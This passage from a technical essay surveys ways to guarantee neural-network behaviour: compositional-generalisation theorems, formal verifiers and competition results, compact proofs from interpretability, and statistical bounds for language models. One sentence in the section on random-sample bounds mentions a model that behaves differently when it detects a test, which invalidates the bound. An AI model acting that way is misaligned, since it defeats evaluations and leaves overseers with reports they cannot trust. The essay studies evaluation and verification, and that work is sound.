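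In fact, the 19 cells provide no evidence that the target is additive, because some additive function fits any 19 values in those cells. Each further cell does provide a check, since additivity requires

f(i, j) − f(i, 1) − f(1, j) + f(1, 1) = 0.

One failed check refutes additivity, but passing some checks doesn't prove it.

A network is additive by construction if one part receives only i, another receives only j, and a final step adds their outputs. If such a network is right on the 19 cells and the target is also additive, the network is right on all 100. Inspecting the network cannot establish that the target is additive, because that is a fact about the task.

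### Images as sums of objects

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an image. In object-centric models, the list has a separate part for each object, called a slot. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023), by Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, studies decoders that draw an image for each slot and add these images together:

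decoder(z₁, …, z_K) = φ₁(z₁) + … + φ_K(z_K).

The training images must include every value of each slot, but they need not include every combination. For example, a ball and a cube might each appear at every position, but never both in the left half of the image. The proof starts with a theorem that gives conditions under which the trained decoder draws each object correctly for every value of its slot. Then, since φ₁ doesn't depend on the other slots, the decoder draws the same ball wherever the cube is, so the sum is correct for every combination.

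This requires that no object in the real images affects how another looks. It also covers only the decoder. The encoder has to assign the right slots to a new combination to recognise its objects, and an additive decoder does not ensure that.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), by Lachapelle and colleagues, weakens the assumption. It requires only that changing one slot never alters the effect of changing another, which is the four-cell check above in continuous form. This condition holds when each pixel depends on a single object, and also when two spotlights overlap and their brightness adds. It fails when one object hides part of another, because moving the object in front changes how much of the other is visible.

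### Additive energies

Kinds of objects and backgrounds do not determine a photograph, since many different photographs show a waterbird on land. Mahajan and colleagues therefore assume that the attributes contribute additively to the logarithm of an image's probability instead of to its pixels. For an image x with attribute values z₁ to z_m, they assume

p(x | z₁, …, z_m) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z₁, …, z_m).

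The energy E_i is high if x fits the value z_i badly, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their benchmarks, Waterbirds, has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. Suppose the training data contain no waterbirds on land. For every image x, the grid identity gives

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | waterbird, water) + log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + constant.

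The constant is the same for all images and follows from the probabilities having to add up to 1. The three groups in the training data therefore fix the fourth. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the same holds for any combination that the training combinations would fix in an additive grid. They also show that, with two attributes, no other combination is fixed, because a model can match every training group and still be wrong about it.

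Learning the probability of every possible image is impractical, so the CRM method trains a classifier instead. The classifier's score for each group is the sum of one learned term per attribute, plus the group's own offset. The training data provide no offset for a group missing from them, so CRM calculates one from an average over the training images. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right on the training groups for every possible image, and it is known how often each group will occur in use, the adjusted classifier's probabilities are exactly right on the new groups too.

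In a simple simulation, points scatter around four centres, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the training data leave out the last group. The best classifier for the three training groups assigns the point (−1, −1.2) to the group around (1, −1), the nearest of the three training centres. CRM's adjustment adds a fourth region around (−1, −1).

The theorem's base set has finitely many groups, but the theorem requires exact probabilities within each group, which no finite number of photographs can provide. It also requires exact probabilities for images that hardly ever occur in the training groups, and a photograph of the missing group is likely to be such an image.

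Mahajan and colleagues tested the method by removing one group at a time from the training and validation data, then evaluating on all groups. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst group, averaged over the choice of removed group. "Best alternative" is the best result among three other methods designed for uneven groups.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best alternative | CRM | CRM, no group missing |
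|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 43.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift (cat or dog, indoors or outdoors) | 60.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI (relation between sentences, negation) | 7.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxicity, group mentioned) | 55.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

The calculated offset accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, CRM's accuracy fell to 55.7% on Waterbirds and 30.4% on MultiNLI. If the theorem's assumptions held exactly, a missing group would not lower accuracy, but on MultiNLI it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Additive energies are therefore a useful approximation for these data, but the theorem does not guarantee the trained classifiers' performance.

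A sixth benchmark, NICO++, has 60 kinds of object and 6 contexts, and its training data contain 337 of the 360 combinations. Leaving out 23 combinations can't disconnect a grid this size as long as every kind of object appears, so the coverage condition holds. CRM's worst-group accuracy was still only 40.3%, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training.

### Computations with several steps

In the grid and the energy model, the components combine in a single sum. Yuanpeng Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, considers programs in which the result of one step becomes the input of another, and gives a condition meant to be necessary and sufficient for provable compositional generalisation.

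The main example takes three binary digits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, as input. The first step computes z = x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, and the second computes y = z ⊕ x₃. Training covers six of the eight inputs, and the network has to generalise to the other two, 100 and 110. The training data include each input and its y, but not z.

The training set must cover every input that each step of the correct program will receive. For 110, the first step receives 1 and 1, which also happens for the training input 111. The second step receives 0 and 0, as it does for 000. The network must then meet three conditions:

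- It has the same steps as the program. One part computes a hidden value h from x₁ and x₂, and another computes the answer from h and x₃.
- If two training inputs have the same h, they also have the same z.
- On the training inputs, h takes no more values than z does, which here means two.

The third condition matters because h could otherwise have different values for the pairs 00 and 11. The pair 11 occurs in training only with x₃ = 1, so on the input 110 the second part of the network would receive a combination of h and x₃ that it never received in training, and its answer could be anything. If h has only two values, it must have the same value for 11 as for 00, so training on 000 has already fixed the right answer for 110.

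The general proof is by induction over the steps. If a step's inputs match those in some training example, in both the program and the network, then its outputs match too, and these become inputs to later steps. At the last step, the network's answer equals a correct answer it produced in training.

Li trained this network 25 times with a penalty and added noise that push h towards fewer distinct values. It answered both test inputs correctly every time. An ordinary network fitted the training data perfectly but got both test inputs wrong every time, and so did versions that violated any one of the conditions. In one of these, Li removed 001 and 011 from the training set. The correct answer for each of the four remaining training inputs is its second digit, but copying the second digit gives the wrong answer for both 100 and 110.

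Li also applies the theory to the "jump" test in SCAN. The network has one code for each word's grammatical role and another for its meaning. If training makes the role codes as simple as the data allow, "jump" gets the same role code as "run". The network then processes "jump twice" the same way as "run twice", and the meaning code supplies the action JUMP. Li assumes that the network attends to one word at a time and that training reaches the simplest codes.

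The sufficiency proof is valid under its definitions, but the necessity claim is weaker than it appears. It assumes that provable generalisation requires every component to have received all its test inputs in training, "or an equivalent condition". The proof uses only the first of these conditions, and the additive grid is a counterexample to it. For a new cell, an additive network can output a number that never occurred in training, yet the 19 cells are enough to prove that number correct. Li had the proof checked in Lean, but that does not test the assumption.

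Checking the conditions on a trained network requires its hidden values and the correct intermediate results. Hidden values are real numbers that are rarely exactly equal, so Li treats them as equal if they are close enough. A proof about a particular trained network would also have to show that the remaining differences never change an answer, as with the programs that Papazov and colleagues extracted.

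### More data and larger models

Most networks in use have no such constraints, so any compositional behaviour has to come from training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the number of training images separately from the number of combinations they covered. Adding more images of the same combinations was not enough for models to generalise to new ones. Models did better when training included more combinations, even when the number of target classes stayed the same.

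Measuring the same 19 cells of the grid a million more times provides no information about interactions in the other 81, while measuring new cells does. Pretraining on other data is not a reliable substitute for measuring new combinations. All the networks that Mahajan and colleagues tested were pretrained, but with ordinary training on MultiNLI, leaving out a group still reduced worst-group accuracy from 68.0% to 7.5%.

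Results on language benchmarks conflict. Ram and colleagues report that standard models often fail on SCAN and on two later benchmarks: CFQ, in which models translate questions into database queries, and COGS, in which they translate sentences into logical formulas. They also cite studies in which transformers succeed on compositional benchmarks. The studies date from 2018 to 2023, so the failures are poor evidence about the much larger models of 2026. Success on a benchmark also would not show that a model handles all combinations, since a benchmark covers only a small fraction of them.

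### When components interact or are unknown

The main objection to all these theorems is that components interact in real tasks. Two medicines that are each safe can be dangerous together, and an AI system built from safe parts might be unsafe in the same way. Often nobody knows what the components are, since there is no agreed list of attributes that make up a photograph or a conversation.

Li accepts that reliable knowledge of a task's structure is hard to obtain, and gives this as one reason for not testing the theory on large real-world benchmarks. Li replies that the theorem shows this knowledge is necessary, but that doesn't help anyone who lacks it.

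A more useful reply is to assume only that each cell of the grid departs from additivity by at most δ. The formula that uses the first row and column combines three observed cells. Each of these, and the predicted cell itself, can add up to δ of error, so the prediction is off by at most 4δ. The choice of observed cells now matters. The 19 cells of a staircase from (1, 1) to (10, 10) also form a connected graph, but the path from row 1 to column 10 uses all of them, so the prediction for cell (1, 10) can be off by as much as 20δ.

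With more than two attributes, we can also allow some interactions and exclude others. For five attributes with ten values each, an additive function requires 46 combinations. If any two attributes may interact, 856 combinations are enough: all those that differ from one fixed combination in at most two attributes. If any three may interact, 8,146 are enough, and if all five may interact, all 100,000 are needed.

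Li describes an earlier theorem by Wiedemer and colleagues that allows components to combine in ways other than addition, provided that the combination rule is known and smooth and the training data cover enough of its behaviour.

Ram and colleagues limit how strongly any part can affect the whole. They describe a model as a series of steps that combine codes for words into codes for longer phrases. They assume that changing one input to a step changes the step's output by at most c times as much. If a word passes through three steps on a single path, changing its code then changes the phrase's code by at most c³ times as much. This limit is an eighth of the original change when c = ½ and eight times the original change when c = 2.

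Finally, a tester can look for interactions directly by checking more cells. Suppose the tester has observed the first row and column of the grid and picks 20 of the other 81 cells at random. If ten of the 81 contain interactions, the tester has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is about 25%.

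## Verifying the network itself instead of its tests

Cai and colleagues proved their networks correct by running them on every case that could occur. When the inputs are real numbers, a verifier instead uses the network's weights to calculate limits on its output for every input in a region.

### Bounds on a region of inputs

Consider a network with two ReLU neurons,

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y),

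where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The specification is that the output never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one operation at a time. The sum x + y lies between −2 and 2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The second neuron has the same range, so the total is at most 4. This bound doesn't prove the specification. No input produces 4, because the first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), but interval arithmetic adds the two maximums without checking whether one input can produce both.

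Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the same inputs. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1, which gives

f(x, y) ≤ (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2 ≤ 3.

The y terms cancel and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still too high. For deeper networks, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before it, until only the inputs remain.

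Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases when the bounds are inconclusive. A ReLU is exactly linear on either side of 0, so the verifier picks a neuron and treats the two sides separately:

- If x + y ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0. Then f is at most (x − y)/2 + 1, which is at most 2.
- If x + y ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x + y. The bound is now (x + y) + (x − y)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron too. If x − y ≥ 0, then f = 2x, and otherwise f = x + y. Both are at most 2.

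The output is at most 2 in every case, which proves the specification for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if all its proofs and counterexamples are genuine, and complete if it always reaches an answer in finite time. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. Splitting every ReLU if necessary makes a verifier complete, but n neurons can lead to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 neurons. Verifiers check far fewer because many neurons stay on one side of 0 throughout the region, and because the bounds often settle a case before all its neurons have been split.

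Other functions are harder to split. A sine curve, for example, isn't straight on either side of any point. Shi and colleagues calculate in advance which splitting points allow the closest-fitting lines. On one network with sine neurons, their method raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%.

### How hard verification is

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A ReLU network can encode a logical formula so that some input violates the specification exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. So there is probably no verifier that is fast on every network. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

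Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the problem is still NP-complete when no layer has more than four neurons. They also study networks whose output becomes their next input, as in a control loop. The task is then to decide whether any starting point in one region ever reaches another region, such as a set of unsafe states.

The difficulty of the problem depends on the time limit. If the verifier is allowed time that grows with the number of steps T, the problem is NP-complete. If T can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem (a limit of a trillion steps takes only 40 bits to write), it is NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. With no time limit, it is undecidable.

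The proof builds a network of width four that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Two of the network's numbers store the tape in their base-4 digits, using only the digits 1 and 3. Most points in the starting region don't encode a tape, so another number permanently flags any run that reads an invalid digit. Reaching the unsafe region then corresponds to the machine halting, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts. The proof requires numbers with unlimited digits, so the problem remains decidable in principle for a network running on an actual computer.

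Another question is what share of the inputs violates a specification. Boetius and colleagues note that calculating this exactly is #P-complete, which is believed to be harder still. Their algorithm instead computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation and keeps tightening them. In one study of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

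### What verifiers handled in 2025

Verification researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound.

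| Benchmark | Property | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Controller stays within a safe set | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Rules for collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | Small changes to pixels leave the label unchanged | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Same | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | Same | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
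| VGGNet-16 | Same | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The time limit was about two minutes per problem for ACAS Xu and 100 seconds for ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The organisers of those three image benchmarks had removed problems that a basic method could solve, so the results understate how often verification succeeds on similar networks. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. More than a third of the problems in ViT, which consists of small vision transformers, went unsolved. Every problem for VGGNet-16, which is about two thousand times larger, was solved, though some of them allow only one pixel to change. Arvan's figure for a language model is 1.75 trillion weights, more than 12,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 has.

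The image properties are also narrow. Each proof covers one chosen photograph and all images that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, which in ViT is 1/255 of the full range. A new photograph will almost certainly differ by more than this from every picture in the test set, so none of the proofs will cover it. The properties for ACAS Xu and cersyve are more useful because they cover wide ranges of positions and speeds, including ones that nobody has tested.

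A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. SoundnessBench consists of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so none of them has a valid proof. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had designed the benchmark.

SobolBox tests a network by running it on well-spread sample points and searching nearby for extreme outputs, then reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. After allowing a rounding tolerance of one millionth, the organisers counted 437 of its results as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. They needed the tolerance because the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues list as a long-term goal verifiers that output proofs a separate, simpler program could check.

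### Test points and a Lipschitz bound

One form of verification does start from a base set. It needs a limit on how much the output can change per unit of distance, called the Lipschitz constant, as does Wittig and colleagues' argument for graph networks. Distance here is the largest change in any single coordinate (the maximum norm).

Suppose a network's output must never be negative, its Lipschitz constant is 5, and its output at some tested point is at least 1. Within a distance of 0.2 from that point, the output can fall by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1, so it cannot become negative. If the network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and distance is the larger of the differences in the two inputs, this rules out negative outputs in a square of side 0.4 centred on the tested point. Nine such squares, centred on the points with coordinates 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in each direction, cover the whole unit square.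 If the output is at least 1 at all nine points, it is therefore not negative anywhere in the unit square. The nine points are not a determining set, because many different networks with this Lipschitz constant could agree on them, but all of those networks meet the requirement.

This method is impractical when there are many inputs. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the same grid would need 3^784 points, or about 10^374.

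The constant has to be calculated from the weights because testing can't establish it, as the tanh networks with a narrow bump between the probes showed. The usual calculation multiplies together a bound for each layer, and the result is often too large. For the two-neuron network above, changing both inputs by a small amount can change each neuron by twice that amount, and adding the two neurons doubles the change again, which gives a constant of 4. But when one neuron's input changes by the full amount, the other's doesn't change, so the true constant is 2. Using an estimate that is twice the true constant halves the radius around each point, which requires about four times as many points in two dimensions and about 10^236 times as many in 784.

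### Induction over time

A recurrent network or a controller runs for many steps. A verifier can treat T steps as one long network with T copies of the same layers, but the calculation grows with T and the result does not cover step T + 1. An inductive invariant can cover every step. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave in a single step. If every state in the set is also safe, the system is safe at all times.

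For example, suppose a network has one number of memory that starts at 0 and updates by

h_{t+1} = ReLU(0.5·h_t + x_t),

where each input x_t lies between −1 and 1. We want to prove that h never exceeds 2. The base case holds because 0 is at most 2. For the inductive step, if h_t is at most 2, then h_{t+1} is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The inductive step concerns a single update with h between 0 and 2, so an ordinary verifier can check it. Yuval Jacoby, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz brought this approach to recurrent networks in 2020, with a method that searches for invariants and so reduces the problem to one about networks without a loop.

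A statement may be true of every reachable state and still fail as an invariant. Suppose a second memory cell stores the previous value of the first, so that g_{t+1} = h_t. The value of g never exceeds 2, but "g ≤ 2" fails the inductive step because it puts no limit on h. The stronger statement "g ≤ 2 and h ≤ 2" passes. Finding the right stronger statement is usually the hard part. With exact arithmetic, the undecidability result of Bournez and colleagues implies that no method can find a checkable invariant for every safe system.

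The cersyve benchmark applies this idea to nine control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds. A trained network marks the states that should form the invariant. The verifier has to prove that every marked state meets the safety constraint and leads only to marked states. The proof must cover the whole bounded state space, not just a sample of states.

As the table shows, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 problems and refuted the other six, where the trained network had not marked a valid invariant. Where the proof succeeds, checking that the system starts in a marked state is enough to show that it stays safe for as long as it runs.

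### Contracts between components

Real systems combine networks with ordinary software and machinery, and analysing a whole system at once is rarely feasible. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees under certain assumptions. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule. If the first component guarantees property P whenever A holds, and the second guarantees A, then the combined system has property P.

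Suppose engineers have proved that a car's braking program always stops the car in time, provided that the estimated distance to an obstacle is never more than two metres too long. If a verifier proves that the network producing the estimate meets this condition, the car always stops in time. Neither proof needs the details of the other component, so if engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the network's proof.

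*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, software that supports this division of labour. An engineer writes the network's contract once. Vehicle translates it into a query for a network verifier and into a statement that a theorem prover can use in a proof about the rest of the system. It can also turn the contract into a loss function, so that training pushes the network towards meeting it.

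Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose one component guarantees x ≤ 1 if y ≤ 1, and another guarantees y ≤ 1 if x ≤ 1. Together, these contracts don't guarantee that x and y are at most 1. If each component instantly copies the other's output, both satisfy their contracts, but x = y = 5 is still possible because neither assumption holds in that case.

The circular argument is sound if both properties hold at the start and each component guarantees its property at step t + 1 assuming only that the other's property held up to step t. By induction, both properties then hold at every step. In the example, if each component copies the other's output from the previous step and both start at 0, then x and y never exceed 1. A proof with circular contracts is valid only if it checks both the timing and the starting values.

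The harder practical problem is to find assumptions that are weak enough for one component to guarantee and strong enough for the other to rely on.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

The verifiers in VNN-COMP do not require an explanation of how a network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce one by reconstructing the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an explanation can shorten a proof about all inputs.

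They trained small transformers to return the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which allows about 16.8 million inputs. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head and no further processing. They trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%.

All 151 use much the same method. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number nearly always receives the most attention. The layer then copies whichever number received the most.

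Gross and colleagues turned this description into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy when all inputs are equally likely, and includes a proof that the bound holds. They measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
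| Run the network on every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Also use the structure of the attention scores | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |

The first strategy tests the whole domain and requires no understanding of the network. The second relies on the output being a combination of separate contributions from attention and from the last number in the list. It examines only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, and assumes the worst-case order. This takes about four million times fewer operations than the first strategy, and the number of operations grows much more slowly with K. For lists of ten numbers, the first strategy would have to run about 10^18 inputs, while the second would need only about six times as many operations as for lists of four. But the second strategy guarantees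 the right answer on only 95.3% of inputs, and the network may be right or wrong on the other 790,000 or so.

The third strategy's proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and among proofs of similar length, a more faithful description of the network gave a tighter guarantee. For example, leaving out one refinement from the third strategy hardly changed the proof's length but lowered the guarantee to 34.9%.

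The guarantees weaken because the description is not exact. For example, the order of the numbers also has a slight effect on attention. Removing this effect barely changes the average accuracy, so an experimenter might reasonably ignore it, but a proof has to allow for the most damage an effect of that size could do. These allowances add up when there are several such effects. If a hundred of them each shift a score by up to 0.01 in random directions, the total shift is typically around 0.1, but a proof that doesn't establish their directions has to allow for a shift of 1.

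Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and say that the way they compound is a key obstacle. In a network with many layers, the worst-case error estimate can grow at each layer until the guarantee is useless, even if the actual errors stay small. Mohsenvand's proofs about ancestor questions avoided this problem because a finite table described each trained block exactly.

Later work has also valued compact proofs as a test of explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe how two research groups published contradictory explanations of networks trained on the same task. They compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judge compact proofs promising because they meet many of the criteria. That is a reason to use compact proofs in research, but it isn't progress toward a guarantee for a large language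 model.

### The specification and the world outside the network

Most of what people want from a network has no precise definition. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely difficult to state formally which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. Verifiers therefore prove substitute properties, such as that small changes to a picture don't change its label. This property doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a network that labels every picture "cat" also has it.

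In safeNLP, another VNN-COMP benchmark, the specification is a substitute that is far from the intended property. One of the benchmark's networks is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants and computed the smallest box containing all the variants' lists. The specification requires the network to give the same answer everywhere in each box.

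α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 433 proofs and 647 refutations. But somebody may phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box, and no proof covers that case. A refutation may also be harmless, because the offending point in the box need not correspond to any sentence.

A proof about a controller also depends on a model of its surroundings. In one benchmark on the stability of a flying quadrotor, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties, but only for the controller connected to that network. The proofs apply to the original equations only if somebody has bounded the approximation error and allowed for it, and to a real quadrotor only if the equations also describe its motors and the wind well enough.

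This is harder still when the network's input comes from a camera. Another benchmark, for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, puts an image generator in front of the network. The generator produces a view of the taxiway from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for everything else in the scene. The verifier can then cover every view the generator can produce, but the proof doesn't extend to conditions the generator can't produce, which might include a wet taxiway at dusk.

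Calculations on a network's weights cannot establish that a model of its surroundings is accurate. That evidence has to come from measurements of real flights and taxiways, so applying the model to unmeasured conditions is again inductive inference. The same limit applies to proposals to require proofs for advanced AI.

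## Statistical bounds from a random sample

Verification requires a network's weights and gets harder as networks grow. Testing on a random sample requires only a way to tell whether each output is right, but it gives only an upper bound on how often the system fails, which is much weaker than a proof that it never does. With some extra structure, though, a random sample can also support exact claims.

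### The bound for a finite class

Suppose a learner receives N examples, drawn independently from a fixed distribution D, and picks a function from a finite class H that is right on all of them. The function's error rate is the probability that it is wrong on a new input from D. We want this to be at most ε.

A function with an error rate above ε is right on all N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). H has at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |H|·e^(−εN). This is no more than δ if

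N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) presents this as a basic result of the theory that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and "approximately" refers to ε.

For a class of 2^1000 functions and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 69,775 examples. Reducing δ to one in a million adds only about 900. Identifying one of 2^1000 functions exactly can take as many as 2^1000 − 1 tests. One reason Servedio gives for not demanding exactness is that ruling out rare "corner cases" may require seeing every possible input.

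The bound limits how often the function fails, but not on which inputs. If 1% of the emails a spam filter receives are in Welsh, the filter could misclassify every one of them and still have an error rate of 1%.

The inputs in use also have to come from D. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most cε. If the same filter moves to an office where half of all emails are in Welsh, Welsh emails become 50 times as common and the error rate rises from 1% to 50%. If some inputs in use never occur in testing, no finite c exists and the bound does not limit the error rate. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can cause such a shift by itself.

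### Three divided by the number of tests

For a single finished system, H has one member and the formula becomes N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3. So if a system passes all N random tests, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

A thousand tests without a failure support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and a limit of one in a million requires three million such tests. If a service answers 100 million questions a day and its operator can accept one serious failure a day, the operator needs 300 million tests without a failure.

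This rule requires the system to be fixed before the tests. If a developer builds 1,000 versions and keeps one that passes, H has 1,000 members and the limit rises to about 10/n. If the developer repairs the system after each failure and then reuses the same test inputs, H also includes every version the repairs could have produced.

### No free lunch

In 1996, David Wolpert published a result now called a no-free-lunch theorem. Let X be a finite set of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and let a learner see the correct answers on some subset S. Averaged over all 2^|X| possible target functions, the learner's error rate on the inputs outside S is exactly ½, whatever method it uses. The proof applies the lookup-table argument from the beginning to each untested input.

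In a common textbook version for random samples, for any learner that sees fewer than |X|/2 examples, there is a distribution and a target function for which the learner's error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

This is consistent with the finite-class bound. If H contains all functions on X, ln|H| is about 0.69·|X|, so the bound requires about 69 times as many examples as there are inputs to guarantee an error rate of 1%. A useful guarantee needs a smaller class or a preference order among functions. The theorem's average gives equal weight to every function, and nearly all functions have no pattern to learn, so the theorem doesn't show that learning fails on real tasks.

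### Bounds for language models

For large networks, the finite-class bound is usually vacuous, meaning it permits results no better than guessing. A billion weights of 16 bits each make ln|H| about 11 billion, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% would require about 1.1 trillion examples.

A refined bound uses the length of the chosen function's description instead of the size of the class. Before seeing any data, we fix a binary code for functions, chosen so that no description is the beginning of another. We then assign a fraction 2^−C of the permitted failure probability δ to each function with a C-bit description. These shares add up to at most δ, and the bound holds with C·ln 2 in place of ln|H|. A network with billions of weights can therefore have a useful bound if its description can be compressed enough.

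In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. Their bounds limit the expected log loss, which is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or part of a word) using the model's predictions. They later obtained bounds for much larger models, including Llama 2. But as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out, such a bound applies to the compressed model and may not hold for the original. The Llama 2 bound, for example, applies to a version that stores each weight in two bits.

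*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the internal features it uses rather than by its weights. With 200,000 samples, it bounds the loss at 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 15.62 and 17.97 bits, respectively. With 32,000 samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from uniform guessing.

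These bounds are far from tight. GPT-2 Small's measured loss was 7.37 bits, about the uncertainty of choosing among 165 equally likely tokens. The bound was 14.84 bits, which corresponds to choosing among about 29,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

Some applications keep the weights fixed and learn only a prompt. There are 50,000^20 possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so ln|H| is about 216, and the finite-class bound requires about 22,000 examples for ε = δ = 0.01. That is still a lot for a small project. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tries to reduce this number by giving plausible prompts more weight in advance, which is equivalent to giving them shorter descriptions.

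In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the accuracy of a model's answers, which is closer to what users care about. They fine-tune an existing model of a billion or more weights on problems whose answers a program can check. Only the change to the weights counts towards C. Since a language model picks its words partly at random, the proof treats the random numbers as part of the input, which makes each answer a fixed function of the input.

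If the model gives n answers to each of m training problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ its accuracy on new problems from the same distribution is at least

(measured accuracy) − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

Suppose m = 10,000, n = 16, δ = 0.05 and C = 100 bits. The amount subtracted is then 0.08, so a measured accuracy of 70% guarantees at least 62%. Zhu and colleagues achieved an average compression factor of 14,796 compared with a standard method of fine-tuning. If C were larger by that factor, the amount subtracted would be about 9, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

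The method first trains a model with a large weight change, then trains a second model to imitate it, using a weight change that can depend on as little as one adjustable number. The bound is still valid because it doesn't depend on how the final model was found. The second model kept 84–97% of the first one's performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

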